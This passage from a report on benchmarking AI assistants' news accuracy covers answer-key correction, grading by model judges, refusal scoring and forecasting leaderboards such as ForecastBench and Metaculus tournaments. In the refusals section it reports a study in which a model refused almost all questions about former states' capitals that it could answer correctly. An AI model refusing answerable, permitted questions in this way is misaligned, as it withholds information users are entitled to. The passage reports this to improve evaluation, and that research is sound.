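Another remedy is to correct the key after the test and grade the saved replies again. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, set out a procedure for this. Their subject is the long research reports that AI systems write, and the key lists whether each claim in a report is supported. It works in rounds:

1. A model checks every claim and compares its verdicts with the key.
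2. Wherever it disagrees, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, who may be a person or another model, compares that evidence with the reasons already in the key and accepts or rejects the change.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the key, and only then do the researchers score the model.

To test whether the answer key improved, Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the others. Specialists with PhD-level expertise, working alone, judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger model, they reached 90.9%. Across these audits, the model turned a wrong human verdict into a right one in 22.4% of cases and did the reverse in 2.8%.

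The work took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes a claim. Most of that time went into the first version, and the three audits together took about a third. Of the 621 claims in the test set, experts reviewed 361 in the first audit, 247 in the second and 182 in the third. Checking only a random half of the disagreements in each round still brought accuracy to 85.3%.

Rechecking news answers should be quicker, because the tester mostly has to reopen an article. If each question takes two minutes, which is a guess, one pass through the 2,100 BBC questions would take 70 hours.

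The procedure needs adapting for news because Huang and colleagues correct verdicts that were mistaken, whereas a news answer may have been right when the testers set it. Each entry should therefore keep its old values, with their dates and the reason for every change, as in "147,000, set 3 July 2025; replaced 1 August, official revision". Anyone who publishes a score should also state which version of the key they used, as Huang and colleagues do, and they keep a log of changes too.

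The other problem is that an audit starts only when an assistant's answer disagrees with the key. If the key contains an early mistake and the assistant repeats it, nobody looks again. News testers should go back to the sources for every question, or at least compare the replies of several assistants. The key may also gradually come to favour the models whose answers prompt audits. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever changes add up to more than 5% of the verdicts.

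### How a correction can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and news outlets later correct the answers to 10 of them. Systems X and Y each get 80 of the other 90 right. On the 10 that change, X always gives the answer first reported, while Y gives the corrected answer on 6 and the first reported answer on 4.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 90 questions with stable answers | 80 | 80 |
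| 10 corrected questions, same-day key | 10 | 4 |
| **Total, same-day key** | **90** | **84** |
| 10 corrected questions, corrected key | 0 | 6 |
| **Total, corrected key** | **80** | **86** |

X leads Y by six points on the day but trails by six after corrections to the answer key, though neither system's replies have changed. Six questions cause the whole reversal, because each correction takes a point from X and gives one to Y, moving the gap by two points.

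If outlets later correct *c* answers out of 100, the gap between two systems can change by at most 2*c* points, so any lead larger than that is safe. With 10 corrections, X would have needed a lead of more than 20 points on the same-day key to be sure of staying ahead. In the BBC study, Gemini 3 Flash beat Grok 4 by about a dozen questions out of 2,100, so seven corrections to the key could in principle have reversed their order.

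If the testers checked only the questions where an assistant disagreed with the key, they would find some of these errors. If they ran X alone, its answers would match the old key on all 10 questions and they would correct nothing. If they also ran Y, its six later answers would prompt six corrections, and the scores would be 84 for X and 90 for Y. The ranking would be right, but both scores would be four points too high.

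Whether X should lose the points depends on when the corrections appeared. Y gave the later answer to six of the questions, which suggests that a source already had the right information when the testers asked, unless Y was guessing. It is therefore fair for X to lose those six points. For the other four questions, perhaps no correction existed yet and neither system could have found one. Leaving those four out gives X 80 out of 96 (83.3%) and Y 86 out of 96 (89.6%). Keeping them in is better for measuring how often users received false information, because the first report misled users whether or not the assistant could have found a correction.

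Growing counts need different treatment because the right answer depends on when the testers asked the question. If the death toll was 12 when they asked and 15 the next morning, 12 remains the right answer no matter when they grade the response.

### How long to wait before grading

Testers should put the questions to the assistants on the day of the news, save the replies, and grade them later. In forecasting tests, grading has to wait until the event happens anyway, but with ordinary news, testers have to decide how long to wait.

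Xu and colleagues found that coverage usually peaks within two or three days of the headline, and that extending their window to 7 or 15 days added little. In their evidence key, the number of ambiguous claims fell by only 109, or 2.5% of all claims, between the headline date and three days later. That probably understates how much the news changes, because o4-mini had the later evidence when it wrote the claims. Facts can also change after coverage ends. The bureau last revised the June jobs figure seven months after the first estimate.

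A two-week delay seems a reasonable default for most stories. It is slightly longer than the 11 days of later reports that LiveNewsBench's question writer can use. Official statistics need an answer key tied to a particular release, because no practical delay is long enough for them.

Testers could recheck the answer key after a day, three days and two weeks, counting the answers that changed each time, instead of choosing one delay in advance. If one system leads by six points, testers can stop rechecking once they expect fewer than three more changes per 100 questions, which would be too few to erase the lead. Rechecking the key doesn't correct mistakes in grading the replies.

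Waiting two weeks matters little for a quarterly test, but it would be awkward for one that publishes scores every week, as RealTime QA did. Such a test can publish a provisional score on the day and a final one later. If assistant X then drops by 10 points while assistant Y gains 2, readers can also see that X tends to repeat first reports.

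## Scoring the answers

The assistants in the BBC study did worse when they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Written answers are also harder to score, because a grader has to judge whether each one is correct and can make mistakes. Scoring a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing the chosen letter with the correct one.

### What each format measures

A multiple-choice question tests whether an assistant can recognize the right answer. The options also show whether the answer is a percentage or a head count, and if the figure the assistant found isn't listed, it can tell that it may have the wrong report. Multiple choice has a serious drawback in a test about news, because Phan and Nguyen cite earlier work in which models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one in their own words.

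A short free-response question requires the assistant to produce the name or number itself, as it would for a user. The grader has to decide whether "roughly 180,000 people" matches an answer key of "180,000".

For long answers, testers split the text into separate claims and check each one, because one answer can contain both true and false claims. The result depends on whether they count answers or claims. In NewsBench, Grok 4.3 made false claims in many more of its answers than GPT-5.5 did, but its answers were also longer. If each claim has the same independent chance *e* of being false, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With the NewsBench figures given earlier, *e* is about 2.9% for Grok and 0.7% for GPT-5.5. At that rate, if Grok's answers had been as short as GPT-5.5's, about 34% would have contained a false claim instead of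 42.9%, so length explains only a small part of the gap.

Some claims cannot be checked. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) covers 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, but the share found to be false stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable. For the most obscure subjects, accuracy is therefore 56% if unverifiable claims are counted as wrong, but more than 96% if they are excluded. Local news probably has the same problem, so testers should report the true, false and unverifiable shares separately.

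### The same BBC questions with and without options

On 6 April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked their six assistants 150 questions twice, once as multiple choice with five options and once as free response. Gemini 3 Pro's results for Hindi and Afrique were incomplete, which left 850 pairs of answers. The assistants got 86.9% right in multiple choice and 70.2% to 71.1% right in free response, depending on the grader.

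Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference. An assistant that knew 71% of the answers and guessed at random among the five options on the rest would score 0.71 + 0.29/5, or about 77%. To reach 87%, the assistants must have chosen the right option on about 55% of the questions they could not answer in their own words.

The drop was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. The ranking stayed the same whichever grader the researchers used. This suggests that multiple choice exaggerates accuracy without favouring one assistant much over another. However, one day's questions are too few to settle the order of assistants with similar scores, and Gemini 3 Pro skipped Hindi, the hardest language in the main test.

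Three models graded the written answers: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the assistants being graded. They had instructions to accept paraphrases and close rounding. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.915. The formula for kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa handles three or more graders by averaging over every pair. All three graders gave the same verdict on 805 of the 850 answers. On the other 45, only two graders agreed, so one of the three pairs matched. The observed agreement is therefore (805 + 45/3)/850 = 0.965. The graders accepted about 70.7% of the answers, and two graders who accepted that share at random would agree 0.707² + 0.293² = 0.586 of the time. Kappa is (0.965 − 0.586)/(1 − 0.586), or about 0.915.

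### Why agreement does not show that graders are right

If all three graders wrongly rejected the same 50 correct answers, they would still agree and kappa would stay just as high, but the assistants' true accuracy would be almost six points above the published figure. Suzgun and colleagues put the uncertainty from disagreement between graders at two or three points, which does not include errors all three share. The researchers plan to have people grade a small sample.

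Models do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

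effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Adding graders helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority judgment of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same quality would have done so almost every time.

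Both tasks leave more room for opinion than comparing a short answer with a key, so news graders may share fewer errors than this. Finding out requires having people grade a sample of the same answers. Even then, a model that agrees with people on most answers can still have a large bias. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model and human raters agreed on the grades for 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. But the model wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, so it estimated GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human raters.

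Testers can correct for a bias like this. If a grader accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and accepts a share *g* of answers overall, then

true accuracy = (*g* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the legal grader, *s* is 61.2/72.0 = 0.85 and *f* is 0.9/28.0 = 0.032. If it accepted 70% of another assistant's answers to the same questions, the corrected figure would be about 82%. This assumes that the grader treats both assistants alike, which may not be true. In the BBC check, graders disagreed more often about answers from Claude and Gemini 3 Flash that surrounded the key fact with a long explanation. Hand-grading some answers from every assistant is therefore safer.

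Human labels also need checking. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), two doctoral students labelled 200 responses and agreed on only 76% of them, so a third person decided the rest. The model grader matched the final labels 92.5% of the time.

### When the grader's training predates the news

A grader may have learned that Vietnam has 63 provinces, while the answer key has the current number, 34. If it grades from memory instead of the key, it will reject the right answer. This error would lower the scores of assistants that find the latest facts.

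Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 graders would follow the answer key even when it was wrong. They replaced right answers in the key with wrong ones and prepared two replies to each question, one matching the original key and one matching the swapped key. The grader had to accept whichever reply matched the key it was given. In a random swap, the new answer came from another question, so the key to a question about a goalkeeper might name someone who never played football. In a plausible swap, it might name another goalkeeper.

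The table shows the percentage of verdicts that five of the graders got right, first with the original key and then with the swapped one. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Grader | SciQ, random swap | FreshQA, random swap | FreshQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 97.1 → 64.3 | 98.0 → 89.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 96.5 → 70.3 | 98.8 → 97.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 98.1 → 69.7 | 98.9 → 97.2 |
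| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0 → 85.2 | 97.7 → 93.9 | 98.8 → 98.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 97.6 → 95.1 | 100.0 → 99.7 |

On SciQ with a random swap, GPT-4o did no better than a grader that rejected every reply, which would score 50%. The graders' most common failure was rejecting a reply that matched the swapped key. The drop in scores almost disappeared when the grader believed the swapped answer, which suggests that the graders understood the task and were overriding the key.

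News is usually closer to the plausible swap, as when one minister replaces another. The drop was also small for FreshQA questions with fast-changing answers, probably because the graders' training favored any one answer less strongly. The risk is greatest with surprising events, because they conflict with the patterns in the grader's training data. Changing the instructions helped only partly. Firmer wording cut GPT-4o's drop on FreshQA with random swaps from 32.8 points to 21.5, but asking it to reason step by step raised the drop to 35.0.

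More recent evidence suggests that a model can grade these answers accurately. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested models on deaths and changes of office that happened after all of their training cutoffs. One of the researchers labelled 800 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts and disagreed with the grader on only 6. The grader's cutoff may have been later than some of the events, so this result may not apply to a grader that has never seen the news.

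Zhang and colleagues grade LiveNewsBench answers with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released between GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4.1 can answer few of the questions itself without search, but that is not a problem as long as it follows the answer key, and its training will seldom incline it strongly toward a different answer on such recent details.

Testers can reduce the risk by using the model less. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program first looks for an exact match between a search answer and the key, and the model grades only the answers that don't match, so it can't reject an answer that is identical to the key. Testers can also repeat Lee and colleagues' check on their own questions by giving the grader each answer from the key, rewritten as a sentence, and counting how many it rejects.

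A grader without an answer key or search is much less reliable on recent events. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy as a fact-checker was 70.1% on older claims but 48.7% on claims from after its training. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a model that judged 800 false claims about eight events it had no reliable knowledge of. It said it had no basis for a verdict on 17% to 63% of the claims, depending on the event. For many of the others, it relied on general knowledge or recognized a familiar conspiracy theory. A grader can't detect a false death toll in these ways, so graders of long news answers need search and the option to reply "cannot determine", as in the instructions used in *Fact-check?* (2026).

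### Refusals and hedges

The graders in the BBC check marked "I could not find this" as wrong, just like a false answer. Under that rule, an assistant has nothing to lose by guessing. The alternative is to give one point for a right answer, none for declining, and to subtract a penalty for a wrong answer. Here are two imaginary assistants on 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty of 0.5 | Score, penalty of 1 |
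|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 18 | 2 | 71 | 62 |
| Assistant B | 72 | 6 | 22 | 69 | 66 |

A scores higher than B with the smaller penalty but lower with the larger one. They tie when the penalty is two-thirds of a point, because A's 8 extra right answers gain as many points as its 12 extra wrong answers lose.

The penalty also determines when an assistant should guess. If it has a probability *p* of being right and the penalty is λ, guessing earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 0.5, an assistant should answer if it is more than 33% sure, and with a penalty of 1, if it is more than 50% sure. The choice of penalty depends on how much harm a false answer does, and readers may disagree about that, so testers should publish the three counts so that anyone can apply another penalty.

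A reply of "I cannot confirm this yet" should earn the full point if the answer key shows that nobody knew the answer at the time. Otherwise it counts as declining to answer. A reply such as "Early reports say seven councillors, but I can't confirm it" gives an answer, so the grader should mark "seven" against the key and record the hedge separately. If the correct answer is seven, "Between five and eight" should not get credit unless the key allows a range.

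Model graders are good at spotting plain refusals. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), people agreed with the grader on all 200 answers in one check. Agreement was only 83.3% in another check, which used three categories and included ambiguous or changing facts. Lee and colleagues also cite evidence that graders favour answers that express no doubt, so hand-checked samples should include plenty of hedged replies.

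A model may refuse questions that it can answer correctly. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained a model with a grader that had wrongly rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. The model then refused 98% of new questions about such capitals, but when Yue blocked "I don't know" as a reply, the model answered 94% of them correctly. The overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem. A news test should therefore report refusals by topic and language as well as in total.

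### Whether a citation supports the claim

Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether its citation supports it. If an assistant correctly reports that seven councillors in Port Ellery voted to close the ferry but links to Monday's preview of the vote, the claim is true but the citation does not support it. If the local paper misprints the count as six and the assistant repeats it with a link to that report, the citation supports a false claim.

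Testers should score citations separately, using two measures: the share of claims that have a supporting citation, and the share of citations that support their claim. Suppose an answer makes four claims and gives one link for each of the first three, but only two of the links support their claims. The first score is 2/4, or 50%, and the second is 2/3, or about 67%. An assistant could raise the second score by citing only the claims that are easiest to support, so testers should report both.

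The citation counts in the BBC study do not show whether the linked pages supported the answers. Suzgun and colleagues cite a study of medical answers in which 30% to 50% of statements lacked adequate support from their sources.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) shows that support and correctness can differ widely. People rated a chatbot's answers to students' questions about university policy from 0 to 2 for support (staying within the documents the chatbot had retrieved) and for correctness. The answers averaged 1.63 for support but only 1.24 for correctness. GPT-5.4, given the same documents, came close to the human average for support, at 1.67, but overrated correctness, at 1.44. Its agreement with people on individual answers was modest for support (kappa of 0.40) and poor for correctness (0.14).

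The grader has to see the cited page. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), model graders preferred answers with more diverse citations, although they could not open the links. The grader's need to see the page is another reason to save it on the day of the test, since an editor may later remove the sentence that supported the claim.

A page can also support a claim but be out of date. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave graders answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The graders saw descriptions of both documents and, in some runs, a record of which standards were still in force. For 24 of the outdated citations, the researchers removed the replacement from the record, so the old standard appeared current. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 without the record but only 1 with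 the altered record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9.

These graders relied on faulty material, while those in Lee and colleagues' experiment overrode it. Perhaps graders follow what they are given unless it contradicts something they learned well in training. If so, they will usually accept an outdated news report, because they learned nothing about the event that would contradict it. When warned that the record was incomplete, all three models again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but they also went back to wrongly flagging standards that were still in force. A grader checking news citations should therefore get the date of the question, the date of the cited page and any later report that the tester has found.

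## Asking before the event and grading afterwards

A forecasting test asks about events before they happen, so no model can have memorized the answers. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) chose such questions for *ForecastBench* partly because they could not rely on estimates of models' training cutoffs.

Asking before the event works only if the outcome is still open, which rules out events decided in advance, such as Vietnam's provincial merger. A live forecasting test also can't be repeated, because a system tested later could look up the outcome. This is another reason some researchers use backtests.

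### Judgement more than reporting

To put the chance of a rate cut at 70%, an assistant has to weigh how often central banks cut in similar conditions, what has changed since the last meeting and how much could still change. This is a different skill from reporting the news accurately, and an assistant could be good at one and bad at the other.

Some results suggest that forecasting scores depend only weakly on search. Karger and colleagues gave recent news articles to models from 2024, and the models' forecasts did not improve. In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. The bot with the AskNews search service did not clearly beat the one with no search.

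Stronger systems seem to benefit more from search. Metaculus (2026), in a review of its own tests and about 80 outside sources, cites a live test of AIA Forecaster, whose error score was 3.6 times as high without search. The review also describes bots that mistook an open question for a settled one and gave a near-certain forecast, which would matter just as much in a news test.

A forecasting score is therefore weak evidence of how accurately an assistant reports that day's news, but better evidence of whether its confidence matches how often it is right.

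### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better.

Suppose a system gives a 90% chance of a rate cut, an 80% chance that a bill passes and a 20% chance that a strike ends by Friday. All three things happen:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
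| Bill passes | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Strike ends | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| **Average** | | | **0.23** |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The system gave the correct outcome more than a 50% chance on two of the three questions, but its average was only slightly better than 0.25 because its confident wrong forecast about the strike added so much error. If it had given the strike a 40% chance, its average would have been about 0.14.

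The squaring also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event's true probability is *p*, the expected score for a forecast of *f* is

*p*(*f* − 1)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term (*f* − *p*)² is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, so a forecaster does best by stating what it believes. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, it would do best by exaggerating. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 100% has an expected distance of 0.30, which is better than the 0.42 for a forecast of 70%.

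The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. Two equally skilled systems can therefore get different scores if they answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty.

Since March 2026 ForecastBench has mainly reported the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, a post by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50, but the index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. The post also claimed that the index rewards honesty in the same way as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that for a single question the index is just 100 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome in percentage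 points, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, acknowledged the error.

### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the two halves:

- 250 market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet on events or state probabilities. One example is "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?"
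- 250 dataset questions come from data series on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. A program fills in a template, for instance to ask whether there will be more riots in the Philippines over the next 30 days than the recent average.

A system gives one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. Market questions as a group and dataset questions as a group each make up half of the overall score.

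The program draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which gives the organizers time to survey human forecasters when they want a comparison. On the same day it records each market's price, which is the probability its users collectively give the event. Entrants in the main competition see this recorded price next to the question. They can use any method, including search, so they can look up a newer price.

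| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −10 | The program draws the questions and freezes the market prices |
| 0 | Teams receive the questions and have 24 hours to submit forecasts |
| About 10 | A new system enters the preliminary ranking, once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved |
| 50 | The system enters the main ranking |

The short window leaves less time to game the test. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds say in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that every submission becomes public a day later, so others can check that a forecast came before the event.

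### The wait for results

The organizers chose 50 days because they found that a reliable estimate of a system's accuracy requires about that much data. OpenAI's GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025 and was not due to appear in the main ranking until 20 October. A forecasting test is therefore a slow way to measure a new model's accuracy, even when most of the questions are short-term.

The preliminary ranking is faster but covers only dataset questions, and it can change. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026 by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the human experts in March and only one still did in mid-April. The organizers consider the early rankings fairly stable, but several systems score so close to the human experts that small changes can move them above or below the experts'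 score.

Many market questions stay open much longer than 50 days. In Karger and colleagues' design, the program scores each forecast on an open question against the crowd's forecast from the day before, then replaces this provisional score when the question resolves. Suppose one system gives an event a 90% chance, while another system and the crowd both give it 60%. The two systems' provisional scores are (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 and 0, where lower is better. If the event happens, their final scores are 0.01 and 0.16, so the first system now ranks above the second.

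If the crowd's probability *c* is right, this does no harm on average, because by the formula above every forecaster's expected final score is its provisional score plus the same amount, *c*(1 − *c*). But a system with information the crowd lacks will lose points until the crowd catches up or the question resolves, so provisional scores are least informative about systems that are better than the crowd.

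The answers to dataset questions can change too, because the program always uses the latest version of the data. For example, the September revision would have changed the answer to "Will American employers add jobs in June 2025?" from "yes" to "no".

### From a clear human lead to likely parity

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. In July 2024, 39 of them forecast a sample of 200 questions. Karger and colleagues compared the superforecasters' median forecast on each question with forecasts from 500 members of the public and 17 models. The public scored 0.121, almost the same as the best model.

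| Results published | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| First results, from the 2024 round | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi AI's system and a preview of Grok 4.20) |

These are Brier scores, and the last two rows include the adjustment for difficulty, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The superforecasters' forecasts are the same in all three rows, but their score differs between rows because more questions resolved and the scoring method changed.

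In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary ranking, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

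The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the direction tested, 41% of the time. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a real difference that the test could easily miss, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August.

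The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, that they could change as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with 2024 relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

### Are the human forecasts too old?

A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. The company has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but several of its points are sound.

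The superforecasters predicted events after July 2024 using information available at the time, and their forecasts don't become less accurate with age. A bigger problem is that today's systems answered different questions. A small error in the difficulty adjustment could create or hide a gap as small as the ones in dispute. Human forecasters may also have improved since then, especially by using AI. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

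Good Judgment also argues that the exercise did not show superforecasters at their best, because they worked largely alone, under time pressure and with little updating. This is only partly right, since Karger and colleagues say that participants could see and discuss each other's forecasts from about halfway through the nine-day exercise. But each question got only about eight forecasts, and some got as few as three, while Good Judgment says its clients usually get at least 16.

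Its complaint about the questions is harder to answer. The institute values market questions because they often require judgement about one-off events. But its examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Historical data helps a lot with both, so a higher score on market questions doesn't necessarily show good judgement about unprecedented events.

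Good Judgment also cites as evidence a *Financial Times* backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' advantage over the market was small. A forecast of 92% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with 0 for a forecast of 100%.

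The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. Alexander (2026), writing on 19 November after talking to people at the institute, still cited the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters match top humans on ForecastBench. Until the new results are published, nobody can say how current systems compare with superforecasters on the same ForecastBench questions.

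### Does a forecast add anything to the market price?

A system given a good forecast in its prompt can score well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 did almost exactly this, with forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the price unchanged.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much the price is worth. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without it, and these are the typical scores on market questions:

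| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the frozen price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the models did barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, they improved by about 16 points but would have done better still by copying it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so their score includes help from the market. They added about five points beyond the market price.

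Dominus then tested every entry with at least 50 resolved market questions as of 11 August 2026. Of these 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. That allowance is necessary because some entries will look good by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and even if none of them had any real advantage, about two would pass an ordinary significance test. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the only two that did.

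Dominus argues that both should be read without the correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were part of the design from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it was ahead on many of the same questions.

The 442 entries did worse than the price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus describes this as the price they were shown, but that price had been frozen ten days earlier and was less accurate. On a set of 3,175 questions, the frozen price had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the newer one. Fewer entries would have lost to the frozen price, and the best might have clearly beaten it. The newer price is still a fair standard for a system with search, which could have looked it up.

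Of the 273 entries with published scores on the leaderboard, 239 scored no better than the newer price and 204 no better than the frozen one, so most did not improve on the market price in either comparison. But the count of 527 is almost twice the number on the leaderboard, so it probably includes many old models, and perhaps runs in which the model saw no price. It covers everything ForecastBench has tested since 2024, and the best systems of 2026 are a small part of that.

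This is consistent with the finding of parity, since Cassi's system can match the superforecasters while most other entries do worse than the market. But a system that scores as high as 70 may have added nothing to the market price it was given. Testers who supply a market price should publish the score for copying it next to every result, as Dominus recommends.

### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its FutureEval tournaments compare a team of ten bots with ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their records on the site.

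In the spring 2026 tournament, which ran from January to April, a new question opened every two hours and bots had 90 minutes to answer. The Pros had three days for each of their questions, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so no bot could copy them. To choose the bot team fairly, it picked the ten bots that did best on the 198 questions the Pros did not answer, then compared that team with the Pros on the other 99.

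The score for a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the Pros gave it 80% and it happened, the bots' score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about −29. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages for six seasons:

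| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (p = 0.935) |

On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. The bots caught up in under a year. The summer result, published on 1 December 2026, is the best available evidence that good AI systems now forecast about as well as experienced people. That result doesn't depend on forecasts from 2024 or on comparing different sets of questions.

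That result compares teams, however. Ranked individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer season. Most bots are also much weaker than the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, bots compete directly with anyone who wants to enter. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. He works with one of the companies that enter, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

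### Daily Oracle and questions made from finished news

Daily Oracle turns news reports into new true-or-false and multiple-choice questions every day. It has a much steadier supply than a tournament with human question writers, and there is no wait for results because each answer is already in the report.

Daily Oracle's questions are usually written after the event has happened, so they are forecasts only for a model that has neither trained on the event nor found a report of it. This makes Daily Oracle closer to a backtest than to ForecastBench. According to Metaculus's review, as the models' training data aged, accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions over four years of questions. Giving the models newer articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

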